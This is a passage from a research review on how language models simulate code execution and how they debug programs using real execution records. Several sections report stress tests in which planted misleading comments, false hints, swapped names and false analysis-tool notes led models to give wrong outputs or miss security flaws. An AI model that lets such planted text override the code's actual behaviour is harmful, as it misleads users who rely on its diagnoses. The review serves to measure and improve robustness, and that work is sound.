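In some traces, the model simulated the code correctly but then gave the answer suggested by misleading text. One function looks for the longest stretch of a list in which the values alternately rise and fall by 1, starting with a rise. For [2, 3, 4, 3, 4], the answer is 4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked the variable `ans` correctly until it reached 4, then wrote that its final value was 3, the number in the false hint. Without the hint, it followed the same steps and answered 4. In another case, Qwen2.5-72B worked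 out the correct letter counts for a string but answered with an empty list because of a misleading printed message that the function returns one. GPT-4o also gave a wrong answer that matched the misleading comments, although its trace never mentioned them.

Telling a model to ignore misleading comments helped only partly. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote out its steps, it scored 92% on the unaltered LiveCodeBench programs, 70% with misleading comments, and 82% with the comments and the instruction to ignore them.

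Lam and colleagues then tested three reasoning models. These are their results on LiveCodeBench, with OpenAI's o3-mini at two levels of reasoning effort:

| Model | Unaltered | Misleading comments | False hint | Average reasoning tokens, unaltered → false hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | 86.6% | 79.3% | 240 → 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 94.4% | 71.6% | 1,084 → 3,767 |
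| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% | 906 → 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | 94.4% | 97.9% | 1,518 → 3,713 |

When the hint and the code disagreed, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B reasoned for more than twice as long and nearly always gave the answer the code produces. This is hard to explain if their answers came from the surrounding text and their reasoning steps had no effect on them. o3-mini was much easier to mislead. Extra effort helped it resist the comments but made it more likely to fail when given a false hint.

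On four of the 479 LiveCodeBench programs with false hints, QwQ-32B produced more than 32,000 tokens. In one of these traces, it worked out the correct output early, then noted the conflicting hint and began to question that output. It went through the code repeatedly, made up explanations for the difference and finally wrote "Hmm" thousands of times.

### Misleading names

Lam and colleagues also replaced the names in each program with neutral ones such as `Var_1`. When models answered directly, this lowered their scores by 8.2 percentage points on LiveCodeBench but only 2.4 on CRUXEval. The CRUXEval functions are already all called `f`, so their names contain less information about what the code does. The larger drop on LiveCodeBench suggests that models were relying partly on descriptive function names.

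Wrong names can also bias a model's answers. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, gave functions the names of other, randomly chosen functions. The models' answers often shifted towards what the new names suggested, although the code's behaviour was unchanged. The effect was smaller in a test where the models had to infer a variable's type and could find the answer in nearby code. The largest models tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, all from 2024 or earlier.

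### Results from newer models

Newer models seem to reach correct answers through flawed reasoning much less often. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska had programming experts read the explanations behind correct answers on LiveCodeBench without knowing which model had written them. The experts found flawed reasoning behind 55% of the correct answers from Llama 3.2 and 50% of those from Mistral, both small models. The share was 3% for Qwen3-Coder and 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The newer models may have seen the benchmark during training, and the `numberOfPoints` example shows that the experts' labels are not perfect, but the difference is very large.

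*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) also found that a model's reasoning about short programs almost always matched their real execution. The study had DeepSeek's general chat model work through 135 output-prediction questions step by step, then checked the individual claims in its reasoning against the program's structure and real runs. None of the 337 claims about structure was wrong. Of the 920 claims about a particular run, such as how many times a loop repeats, about ten were wrong, and several of these occurred in traces with a correct final answer.

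It is less clear whether newer models still rely on the wording and layout of code. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska rewrote programs without changing their behaviour. When they moved the last one or two passes out of a loop and wrote them separately, GPT-5.2's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 97% to 29%. But all nine models kept a similar fraction of their original scores, between about a quarter and a third. This change requires a suitable loop, so the drop may mostly reflect how many programs they could alter.

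Renaming variables gives a fairer comparison because it applies to nearly every program. After renaming, GPT-5.2 scored 98.5%, slightly more than before, while Gemini 3 fell from 100% to 68%. The study's set-up may have contributed to Gemini's drop, since Gemini scored only 77% on the original CRUXEval questions in this study, whereas Spiess and colleagues measured about 99% for Gemini 3 Pro.

*CodeCrash* predates these models, but a related weakness has persisted. In their main experiment, Liu and Gao asked models to find security flaws in C and C++ functions and added notes that supposedly came from an analysis tool. Some notes falsely said the code contained a necessary safety check. For four of seven newer models, these notes lowered the detection of real flaws by 13 to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False warnings that a check was missing did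 much less harm, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. If the same holds for crashes, a false comment such as "this list is never empty" could do more harm than one that blames the wrong line.

Other evidence is mixed. Liu and Gao cite a test by Thornton on 100 samples in which misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models. But *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed deliberately obscured code. The model may still have understood the logic, but the next person to read the code would see the same misleading names.

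### When a shortcut is good reasoning

Skipping steps can be valid. A programmer who sees that a loop adds 2 to a total 1,000 times will just add 2,000. A model that notices there are no zeros in [4, 7, 1] can conclude that `drop_zeros` returns the list unchanged, without writing out three passes. Both conclusions follow from the code, whereas the guess that `drop_zeros` turns [4, 0, 7] into [4, 7] follows only from the function's name.

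One of Lam and colleagues' examples is open to a more favourable reading than theirs. GPT-4o had to find an input that would make a function return "HI~". The function changes a text according to rules given in a second string. Without comments, the model got the order of the changes wrong and gave an incorrect answer. When misleading comments suggested that most of the operations had no effect, the model chose rules that would leave the text unchanged, and its answer was correct. Lam and colleagues regard this as a failure to reason about the code. But the task asked for any input that worked, and avoiding the complicated branches is a sensible way to find one, although it is a weakness that the model got the idea from false comments.

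Some shortcuts are also reliable. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) examined 452 output-prediction questions that a model answered correctly in every trial, both with the original names and with obscured ones. Only 74.2% of the traces for the original programs showed step-by-step execution. In the rest, the model reached the right answer some other way. The names cannot fully explain its success, because it also answered correctly when they were obscured.

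Programmers rely on names too. Shen and colleagues cite research showing that descriptive names help people find certain defects faster, and that misleading cues in code can give them a false first impression. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compares people and models on deliberately obscured code. It finds that programs that are hard for developers also tend to be hard for reasoning models, and that this tendency is weaker for other models. Suspicious names could still lead models to give wrong answers with high confidence.

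A model can reasonably start from the names in the code, provided it revises its interpretation when the code contradicts them. A crash report makes this easier, because once a user has reported an IndexError on [4, 0, 7], the model can no longer assume that `drop_zeros` does what its name suggests. But it may still attribute the crash to a familiar mistake, such as an off-by-one error, without checking whether that mistake would produce this crash.

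## The view that a diagnosis should rest on running the program

On this view, a model should simulate a program to come up with possible causes of a failure, and the choice between them should rest on a real run. Simulation is useful for getting ideas because the model only has to write text and can start from any input. But if the model forgets one rule of the language, it can reject the true cause. An interpreter applies the language's actual rules, so a log of a real run shows what the program did.

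Errors also build up when a model simulates a long run. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, argue that an execution record avoids this problem because the model can look up the values and only has to judge whether each one makes sense, given what the program is supposed to do. Supplying correct arithmetic to a failed trace helps less, because the model still has to simulate everything else.

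### One diagnostic loop

Suppose a user asks why `drop_zeros` crashes on [4, 0, 7], and the model can run code. Its first hypothesis is that `range(3)` yields 3 as well as 0, 1 and 2.

Before running anything, the model should work out which observation would refute this. If the hypothesis is right, the crash comes when `i` is 3, so a crash at a smaller value would rule it out. Python's error message gives the failing line but not the value of `i`. The model therefore adds a line that prints the position, the length of the list and the list itself at the start of each pass:

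```python
def drop_zeros(xs):
    for i in range(len(xs)):
        print(i, len(xs), xs)
        if xs[i] == 0:
            xs.pop(i)
    return xs
```

A run on [4, 0, 7] prints:

```
0 3 [4, 0, 7]
1 3 [4, 0, 7]
2 2 [4, 7]
IndexError: list index out of range
```

The crash came at `i` = 2, so the first hypothesis is wrong. In the log, the length fell from 3 to 2 during the pass that removed the zero, and the loop carried on, so removing an element too early may be the cause. If so, [0, 5] should crash at `i` = 1. The model runs that input too, and the last line before the error is `1 1 [5]`, as predicted. That line would also correct a model's wrong prediction that Python recalculates the range after the removal.

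The last step is to test a repair. Two possible repairs, checking `i` against the length of the list and building a new list from the non-zero elements, both give the right answer for [4, 0, 7]. Only a further run on [0, 0, 5] shows that the length check leaves a zero behind. The model still has to choose that input and supply the correct answer, [5].

### How much a record can tell

Adnan and Kuhn use information theory to compare kinds of feedback. Suppose that one of a program's n lines, L, is faulty, and that every line is equally likely to be the culprit. The uncertainty about L is then log₂ n bits, or 5 bits for a program of 32 lines. Feedback o reduces it by

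I(L; o) = H(L) − H(L | o)

where H(L) is the uncertainty before the feedback and H(L | o) is what remains on average afterwards. For a given test, the full execution record τ determines the returned value y, which determines the pass-or-fail verdict b. Each step can lose information but cannot add any, so

I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ)

A verdict carries at most one bit of information, and usually much less. If a model tries one of 1,000 equally likely repairs, the verdict carries about 0.011 bits on average, because the model could already have guessed that the repair would fail. These inequalities limit what a model could learn from a record, but it may learn much less.

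The argument applies most strongly to wrong answers. A crash usually happens close to the fault, and the error message identifies the line. When a program returns a wrong value, the message identifies only the test that failed. Adnan and Kuhn therefore gave models execution records only for wrong-value failures. Each record was the program's own code with each line's actual values added as comments.

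They tested this on programs that four Qwen2.5 models had failed to fix in five rounds of repair with ordinary error messages. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, the models repaired 299 of 1,014 programs with the records and solved 227 when they started from scratch the same number of times. The records also reduced the share of attempts that repeated the same code from 28% to 8%. On contest problems from LiveCodeBench, however, the models solved 29 of 449 by starting from scratch and 22 with the records, a difference that could be due to chance.

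A plausible explanation for the contest results is that when a model has misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong algorithm, the record of the run accurately shows a program doing the wrong thing, and no individual value looks out of place.

Haque, Babkin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs*, come closest to a direct comparison of real and simulated runs. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to repair programs from three collections, either with a real execution record in the prompt or by tracing the execution themselves. The real record led to a higher share of correct repairs in five of the six combinations of model and collection. The largest gap was for GPT-3.5 on programs from the RunBugRun collection, where it repaired 44.5% correctly with the real record and 27.0% with its own simulation. On the same programs, GPT-4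 did better with its own simulation (60.2%) than with the real record (55.8%). Both models are old, and a current reasoning model would simulate such short programs much better. But in the experiment by Maimon and colleagues, real runs still gave about twice the benefit of simulated ones, even for a model specially trained in simulation.

### Starting from the real state

Some facts about a run are not in the code, so even careful simulation cannot reveal them. *CRANE-LLM* (Wang, Hernández López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from machine learning. A program crashes because it trains a model on data with 58 features and then applies it to data with 53. Both datasets come from files, so neither number appears in the code. GPT-5 predicted no crash when it had only the code, but it predicted the crash once it could also see the two numbers.

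CRANE-LLM works on notebooks, in which a programmer runs code in separate blocks called cells and the variables stay in memory between them. Before a cell runs, the system finds the variables that the cell uses and summarises their real contents. For a table or an array of numbers, the summary gives the dimensions, the types of the values and whether any are missing. The language model receives this summary with the code, reasons step by step, and predicts whether the cell will crash and why.

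CRANE-LLM supplies the true s_t in the state-transition rule, so the model only has to simulate what follows. Running the cell would show whether it crashes, but a cell that crashes halfway may already have changed some variables, and the programmer would then have to restart and run all the earlier cells again. In one notebook, the faulty cell trained a neural network for 82 seconds before it crashed, while CRANE-LLM predicted the problem in less than two seconds.

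Wang and colleagues tested the system on 111 real notebooks that crash and on the repaired version of each. In the table, a prediction of a crash counts as correct only if the explanation is also right. A model that always answered "no crash" would score 50%.

| Model | Code only | Code and real state |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.1% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 63.1% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5 | 68.9% | 76.6% |

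The gains were smaller when the models only had to predict whether a crash would happen. GPT-5 went from 76.1% to 80.6% on that task, a difference that could be due to chance. The real state was therefore most useful for explaining crashes. With the state available, GPT-5 predicted 88 of the 111 crashes, but its explanations for 10 of those 88 were wholly or partly wrong. Adding documentation for the library functions in the cell made the prompts much longer and improved none of the models' predictions.

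### Logging that the model places itself

CRANE-LLM uses fixed rules to select what to report. In other systems the model chooses what to observe, as in the `drop_zeros` loop. *TraceCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives one language model three roles. First, the model inserts print statements into a program that has failed a test. Second, after the system runs the program, the model reads the output, names a cause and suggests where to log next. Third, it writes the repair. The system keeps a list of repairs that did not work and returns to the best earlier version when a new repair makes the program worse.

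One of their examples is a function that should return only the positive numbers in a list. For [0, 1, −1] it returns [0, 1]. The test's message shows that 0 should not be there, and the inserted print statement shows that the program included it because `0 >= 0` evaluated to true. The condition should have been `> 0`. A reasoning model would probably find this fault by reading the code, so the example illustrates the method but does little to show that it is needed.

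On BigCodeBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 53.8% of the tasks on the first attempt. It solved 78.5% with TraceCoder when logging was removed, and 89.0% with the full system. Most of the improvement therefore came from repeated attempts guided by test results, and the logs added another 10.5 percentage points. Huang and colleagues used the same tests to guide the repairs and to score them, so some of the programs that passed may still contain faults.

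*From Guessing to Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to real faults in Java projects. One fault was in a method that should skip a given number of bytes in its input. A test expected 10 but got 0. A model that had only the code attributed the failure to the line that subtracts the skipped bytes from the number remaining. The paper's system, TraceRepair, added logging and ran the test. One line of output showed that the call to skip bytes had returned 0 and that the loop had ended at once. The program had never reached the subtraction, so the model's diagnosis was wrong. The correct repair was to read past the remaining bytes when skipping fails.

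A log can fit several explanations, so TraceRepair has three copies of the model propose repairs from different angles. One looks for missing safety checks, another traces the wrong value back to its origin, and the third compares the code with its documentation. If none of the repairs passes the tests, the copies use the log to criticise one another's proposals and try again, for up to three rounds. A final copy then writes a last repair from the remaining proposals.

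With DeepSeek-V3.2, TraceRepair correctly fixed 392 of 673 faults in the Defects4J collection. The researchers had told it which line was faulty, which removes much of the work of diagnosis. They also measured what each part contributed, on faults confined to a single method in the older half of the collection:

| Version | Correct repairs |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 102 |
| Debate without logs | 154 |
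| Logs without debate | 158 |
| Both | 177 |

Logs alone and debate alone helped about equally, and using both helped more than using either alone. A model can apparently correct some of its mistakes without new evidence by comparing several hypotheses. But the debate version also used test results, so actually running the program still helped decide which repairs to keep.

Passing the tests did not guarantee a correct repair. TraceRepair produced 452 repairs that passed every test, and two of the researchers accepted 392 of them as correct after comparing them with the developers' own fixes.

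### Choosing the cheapest test

Running `drop_zeros` again takes almost no computation, but rerunning a failed training job for a large language model can occupy dozens of expensive processors. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to find faults in such jobs. An AI agent, a model that can run tools and act on the results, reads the failed job's records and forms a hypothesis. It then picks the test that could reject the hypothesis with the least computation, such as a run on fewer machines or a single operation on an ordinary processor.

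The agent narrows the search from the whole run to one machine and phase, then to a component, an operation and finally a line of code. It then reruns the original job with one change to confirm the cause or the repair.

Wen and colleagues describe how a training run of the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight machines ran out of memory. The run had worked on short texts but failed on texts of up to 4,914 tokens. The records showed that several processors had each requested hundreds of gigabytes at once, but not which operation had made the requests. Requests that large suggested an operation whose memory use grows faster than the length of the text.

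The agent tested this on a single machine with long texts, and the same error appeared in about three minutes. This ruled out communication between the eight machines as the cause. The agent then read the code and found an operation that was creating a huge temporary array. For b texts of L tokens, with n stored entries per text, the array holds

(b · L) × (b · n) × 512

numbers. A small run on an ordinary processor confirmed that the operation creates this array. After rounding, the formula matched all 16 memory requests in the logs exactly. Finding the cause took one test that used about half an hour on one machine.

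Plumbline also addresses a problem that Adnan and Kuhn's results exposed: a record shows what a program did but not what it should have done. Each of its checks compares part of the run with a reference that does not come from the code under test. In one case, a framework loaded some of a model's internal tables with rows and columns swapped. The tables were square, so nothing crashed, and the model's error fell during training as usual. But the error started at 17.08, instead of the 1.48 expected from a correctly loaded model.

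In September and October 2026, the system found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models, and 32 of them produced no visible failure. The agent traced 50 of the 61 to specific code. A second agent rebuilds each finding from the raw records, and a human reviewer confirms it. Wen and colleagues do not compare the agent with one that reasons without running tests, so it is unclear from these figures how much the tests improved its diagnoses.

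### Evidence for every claim

A model with access to a real run may still invent an explanation for what happened. For example, it might blame a video player's crash on a damaged pointer, a variable that holds a memory address. One safeguard would be to require evidence from a recorded run for every claim about a pointer, and to have a second model check that evidence.

Basing a diagnosis on a recorded run suits crashes caused by a bad address. The program often fails long after the address went wrong, so a diagnosis has to trace where the address came from and what changed it. Each of these claims can be checked against the recording, and an invented cause should fail at the first claim that has no matching value there. The second model can also catch a wrong conclusion that the first draws from a real value, unless it makes the same mistake.

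### Two faults taken for one

*Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes crashes at OpenAI that show how sound evidence can still lead to a wrong diagnosis. The crashes happened in Rockset, a data system that ChatGPT uses for tasks such as searching past conversations. When a function finishes, the processor jumps back to a saved address and continues from there. The crashes involved two faults that should not happen in normal code. In some crashes, this saved address was zero. In others, the stack pointer, which marks the current position in the memory where such addresses are kept, was off by 8 bytes.

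Bronson's team examined a few crashes closely and tried to rule out causes one at a time. Every hypothesis that the engineers or ChatGPT could think of had strong evidence against it. There were in fact two unrelated faults, and each produced evidence that seemed to exclude the cause of the other:

| Hypothesis | Evidence against it | What had produced that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty hardware | Crashes in several regions and on several types of machine | A software fault |
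| A fault in exception handling | Crashes in code that never used exceptions | A faulty machine |

The observations in the middle column were true, but they counted against the hypotheses only because the team assumed that a single cause explained every crash. One broken machine cannot cause all the crashes when they occur in several regions, but it can cause some of them. A crash in code without exceptions shows that exception handling did not cause that crash, but it could still have caused others. Bronson writes that the team held on to its early conclusion about a common cause, which is a form of anchoring.

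The team needed to compare many crashes to find the mistake, because examining one more in depth would not have exposed it. The team had a year of core dumps, which are snapshots of a program's memory at the moment it crashes. ChatGPT wrote a script that read part of each dump and sorted the crashes by whether the address was zero or the stack pointer was wrong, and the team ran it on all of them.

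The crashes with a misplaced stack pointer all came from one region and had a clear starting date, and the team traced them to a single physical machine. The crashes with a zero address were spread across many regions. When the team looked at these alone, it found that all of them had happened during exception handling, which it had earlier ruled out as the cause.

The fault was in GNU libunwind, a widely used library. When a C++ program raises an exception, the library abandons the unfinished function calls and jumps to the code that handles the error. It kept the address for this jump in memory that it released one instruction too early. If the operating system interrupted the program at that moment, the system could overwrite the address before the library read it.

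The gap lasted only about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, and the team at first thought this was too short to explain more than a dozen crashes a day. Bronson checked with a rough calculation. Rockset interrupted itself about once every 10⁻² seconds of processor time, so each exception had a chance of about 10⁻⁸ of being hit. An overloaded machine could raise 10⁴ exceptions per second, which gives

10⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁴ crashes per second

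or one crash roughly every three hours. Across all of OpenAI's machines, that was more than enough. The hypothesis had survived an objection that sounded convincing until someone put numbers to it.

### Where real runs fall short

Some failures cannot be reproduced on demand. Bronson's team ran stress tests on the faulty machine for several weeks without reproducing the error. The diagnosis rests on the pattern in the core dumps and on the crashes having stopped once the machine was out of service. Records from the original failures can therefore substitute for a new run, but only if the system was already set up to save them.

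Adding logging can also change the behaviour that a programmer wants to observe. To test this, Huang and colleagues inserted their print statements into 382 correct programs, and 381 still passed their tests. But these were ordinary benchmark programs whose results do not depend on timing. The libunwind fault did depend on timing. It was more than 18 years old, and the crashes appeared only after OpenAI's engineers added a call inside the code that measures processor use. The call made this code use more memory each time it interrupted the program, enough to reach the address that libunwind still needed. Extra measurement exposed this fault, but it could hide one in another program. Plumbline reduces this risk by turning on its more intrusive tools only in a separate rerun and leaving them off in the run that confirms the diagnosis.

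Even an accurate execution record is of little use if the model cannot interpret it. Haque and colleagues found that adding the record to the failing test raised the share of correct repairs in only two of six combinations. In two of the three collections, failed repairs also tended to come with longer records, although harder faults may produce longer runs. Wu and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested GPT-3.5 on 21 recent Java faults. It fixed four on its own, one with a raw execution record in the prompt, three with an interactive debugger, and ten with TraceRepair. The numbers are small and the model is weak by current standards, but the results suggest that a record helps most when the model uses it to test particular hypotheses.

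Collecting evidence in small pieces can be wasteful too. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026) describes an agent that used a line-by-line debugger on a fault in astropy, an astronomy library. Each command required another call to the language model and returned only a fragment of the program's state. The agent made no progress in 29 rounds. A programmer would have set a breakpoint at the suspicious calculation. Choosing that spot requires a good guess about where the state goes wrong, which usually comes from reading the code and simulating parts of it.

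Some systems attempt a repair before a run has confirmed the cause. In *DebugHarness* (2026), a model operates a live debugger until it identifies a likely root cause, but it may stop with a hypothesis it has not fully verified. The system then writes a repair and tests it to check the hypothesis. If a test fails, the model tries again with the new information. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a repair can make the failure disappear without removing its cause, as the extra length check does in `drop_zeros`.

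## Where simulated execution goes wrong

A wrong output does not show which step of a simulated run failed, so Abdollahi and colleagues read the failed traces by hand. They used 427 Python programs, 164 from HumanEval+ (an extended version of HumanEval) and 263 from medium or hard LiveCodeBench problems. Each program had 12 inputs. Five were regular test cases, five were edge cases (such as an empty string, a list with one element or the largest number the problem allows), and two were invalid, such as a string where the program needs a number. The model had to recognise the invalid inputs.

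Four reasoning models worked through every case, producing 20,496 predictions in total. The models were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and an OpenAI model that the paper calls o4-mini in some places and GPT-4o in others. The OpenAI model was probably o4-mini, since GPT-4o is not a reasoning model.

Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the collection and the type of input. Across all four models, it was 94.1% on regular inputs, 89.2% on edge cases and 91.5% on invalid inputs. The models gave 1,716 wrong answers, but the error counts below leave out the 292 on invalid inputs.

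### Finding the first wrong step

For each failed trace, three annotators independently recorded the statement where the trace began to differ from the real run and the reason the trace as a whole went wrong. Reasons included a miscalculation that carried through to the end and a step that does not exist in the code. One trace first went wrong at an ordinary method call because Claude misapplied Python's `split` function. Three more researchers reviewed the labels, and the group settled disagreements by discussion. They then sorted similar failures together, which produced the nine kinds of error.

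The paper doesn't report how often the annotators agreed before these discussions. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), annotators looked for errors in models' solutions to physics problems. On 18 traces, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the step where the first one occurred. Programs should be easier to annotate, because running the code shows the true value of each variable at each step, but choosing the reason for a failure takes more judgement.

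The annotators also may not have seen the reasoning that produced the answers. Abdollahi and colleagues asked the models to write out their thinking and to pay attention to the order of execution and the flow of data, but some companies show users only a summary of a model's own reasoning trace. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes this practice, as does Anthropic's *extended thinking* page for Claude 4 models. The annotated steps may therefore differ from those in the hidden reasoning, with mistakes added or left out.

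### Nine kinds of error

The counts in this table add up the labels for all four models on regular and edge inputs.

| Kind of error | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 670 | Gemini works out 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) as 9 |
| Indexing | 127 | Gemini treats two neighbouring elements of an array as the same |
| Misreporting the final output | 116 | Gemini finds the right string, then scrambles it in the answer |
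| Skipping statements | 113 | Gemini leaves out updates to a value inside a loop |
| Failing to verify a fact or follow the logic | 99 | Claude accepts 2,639 as a prime number, although it is 7 × 13 × 29 |
| Misreading the input | 97 | Gemini reports the wrong length for a string |
| Control flow | 89 | Gemini judges a false condition to be true |
| Misjudging a built-in function | 55 | Claude gives the wrong result for a hash function |
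| Hallucination | 34 | Gemini predicts a time-limit error that does not occur |

The computation example comes from a program that builds a sequence of numbers. Each even-numbered term depends only on its position, while each odd-numbered term from the third onwards is the sum of the two terms before it and the one after it. At i = 3, the correct sum is 8, but Gemini got 9. If a model carries the 9 forward and makes no further mistakes, it will get 16 and 25 for the next two odd-numbered terms instead of 15 and 24, and every later odd-numbered term will also be wrong.

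Other computation errors involved counting or very large numbers. For example, Gemini counted 96 elements in a list of 100, and Claude failed to convert a number around 10¹⁸ to binary, which takes about 60 digits.

Claude's mistake with `range(-11, 0, -1)`, where it simulated iterations of a loop that never runs, counts as an indexing error. It could equally count as misjudging a built-in function, because Claude misunderstood how `range` counts down. Some boundaries between categories are therefore a matter of choice.

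A model can simulate a program correctly and still give the wrong answer. Gemini carried out the program's steps accurately and reached "aaayyyaba", but wrote "aaayyyaab" when it joined the characters for its final answer.

Hallucinations were rare, but they matter for debugging because some are invented failures. Gemini predicted that one program would end with "Time Limit Exceeded", a verdict that programming contest sites give to slow solutions. Python has no such exception. The program may take a while, but it finishes and returns the correct result.

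In another case, Claude had to build a list whose even-numbered terms are factorials. It calculated these terms correctly up to position 28, where the value has 30 digits, and then made up the rest.

Two of the paper's examples are unconvincing. The hash function, MD5, puts each block of input through 64 rounds of arithmetic, so a model could understand it perfectly and still be unable to work out the result in text. The misread input appears to be the researchers' mistake. They write that the string has 28 characters and that Gemini wrongly counted 26, but the string printed in the paper has 26.

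### Ordinary statements and large numbers

Computation errors made up 48% of the labels, more than five times as many as any other kind. The paper's summary ranks control flow errors second, but they are seventh by its own counts.

The locations of the first errors fit this pattern. Of the 1,399 failures whose location the annotators recorded, 746 (53%) began at a basic statement, such as an assignment or arithmetic operation. Another 240 began at a `for` loop, 153 at an `if` condition, 143 at a print statement and 117 at a `while` loop. Assignments are not necessarily riskier to simulate than loops, because most programs contain more basic statements than loops, and a statement inside a loop may run hundreds of times. Comparing the two would require error rates per executed statement, which the paper does not report.

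Computation errors were also common partly because of the choice of inputs. They made up 39% of the errors on regular inputs but 53% on edge cases, which include the largest values each problem allows. The lists in a typical crash report contain smaller values, so miscalculation may account for a smaller share of the errors there.

The annotators read only traces that ended in a wrong output, which left out almost 19,000 correct predictions. *Assessing Coherency and Consistency of Code Execution Reasoning by Large Language Models* found that a trace can reach the right output through contradictory steps. If 1% of the correct answers on regular and edge inputs had flawed traces, there would be about 160 more cases to classify.

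Leaving out these cases could also skew the mix of errors. A mistake in a running total usually reaches the final output, so it is likely to appear in the study. A misjudged condition may not change the output if both branches lead to the same result, and the study would then miss it. The study therefore probably overstates the share of computation errors, though nobody has measured by how much.

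The mix also changes with the task. In *The Path Not Taken*, Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026) adapted the categories to two other tasks. The model had to list exactly which lines of a program would run in the first, and change the input so that the program would take a branch it had previously missed in the second. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Grok-4.

Only 7 of the 483 classified failures in the first task were computation errors. In the largest group, 217 answers included lines that Python does not count as executable. This mistake is weak evidence of whether the model could follow the program. Another 132 responses were empty or incomplete.

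However, the second task produced some mistakes like those that Abdollahi and colleagues had found. In one case, Claude had to choose a string that would give the program an empty line, and it chose the letter "A" followed by a line break. It predicted that `splitlines()` would return "A" and then an empty string, but the function returns only "A", so the program never took the intended branch.

In another case, Claude had to make a function enter a loop but miscounted letters. The loop removes a chosen letter from a text if the letter occurs an even number of times; otherwise, the function deletes the whole text. Claude chose the "b" in "abbkebaniuuwrzvr" and wrote that it occurs four times. It occurs three times, so the function skips the loop and deletes everything. Tokenisation, which Rahmani blames for many of CWM's string errors, may make such counting harder.

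### Failures on simpler programs

One would expect models to fail more often on complicated programs. Abdollahi and colleagues found the opposite when they compared programs by cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent routes through a piece of code. If a flow diagram of the code has N boxes and E arrows between them, its complexity is

E − N + 2

For ordinary code, cyclomatic complexity is the number of places where the program can branch, plus one. `drop_zeros` has one loop and one condition, so its complexity is 3. The programs that models failed on had an average complexity of 2.78, compared with 4.10 for those they got right, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A measure based on the operators and variables in the code was also lower for the programs that models failed on. The number of lines made no clear difference.

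This result is strange given the study's own figures. The average complexity was 3.1 for HumanEval+ and 5 for LiveCodeBench, and the models failed somewhat more often on LiveCodeBench. If complexity had nothing to do with failure, the failed programs should have averaged between 3.1 and 5, but they averaged less than 3.1. The paper also does not explain how it classified programs that a model got right on some inputs and wrong on others, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

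One possible explanation is that cyclomatic complexity describes the source code, while the difficulty of simulation depends on what happens during a particular run. A loop that multiplies the numbers from 1 to 30 has a complexity of only 2, but its result has 33 digits. A program with a dozen special cases has a much higher complexity but may finish after two easy comparisons.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* offers some evidence that models make more errors when a program runs longer. In 2,397 paired comparisons, each using the same Python program with two different inputs, switching to the input with the longer run turned 528 right answers wrong and 147 wrong answers right. Because the code in each pair was identical, its complexity cannot explain the difference. Across different programs in the benchmark, more complex code did not consistently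 lead to more errors.

The number of steps may not fully explain the errors, because longer runs often also involve larger values and longer answers. When the researchers compared predictions within the same type of question and model setting, doubling the number of steps raised the odds of an error by about 5%, but the result was also compatible with no effect.

Models can also become less accurate per step over a long run of simple steps, whereas the p^n calculation assumes constant accuracy. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models that were given the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, partly because models were more likely to make mistakes when the text already contained their own mistakes. Letting the models reason before answering reduced this effect, so it may be weaker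 in the four models that Abdollahi and colleagues tested.

Other studies have found that, as expected, models make more errors on more complex code. In *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (2026), the functions that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 got wrong had an average complexity of 7.42, compared with 3.84 for those it got right. The figures for CodeLlama were similar. *A Tool for In-depth Analysis of Code Execution Reasoning* (2025) reports a moderate to strong tendency across four benchmarks for models to predict fewer outputs correctly as complexity rises.

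DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and CodeLlama, which are not reasoning models, may lose track of branches that a reasoning model can write out one by one. The reasoning model's remaining mistakes would then be mostly arithmetic. But reasoning models still have trouble working out which branches run in complex code. When Hasanov and colleagues asked which lines would run, Claude Sonnet 4 was completely right for 91.9% of the CRUXEval programs but only 59.6% of those in PythonSaga, which have deeper nesting and more recursion. The evidence also suggests that models can make mistakes when simulating even simple-looking functions.

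### Supplying the correct value

If a trace fails because of one miscalculation, giving the model the right number might be enough to fix it. Abdollahi and colleagues tested this on a sample of 439 computation errors. For each one, they wrote and ran a short Python expression for the calculation the model got wrong. They then gave the model the correct part of its trace and the verified result, and asked it to update its reasoning and answer again.

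After this help, 181 of the answers were still wrong, so the models had corrected 258, or almost 59% (the paper rounds this down to 58%). The share corrected ranged from 55% for the OpenAI model to 63% for DeepSeek-R1.

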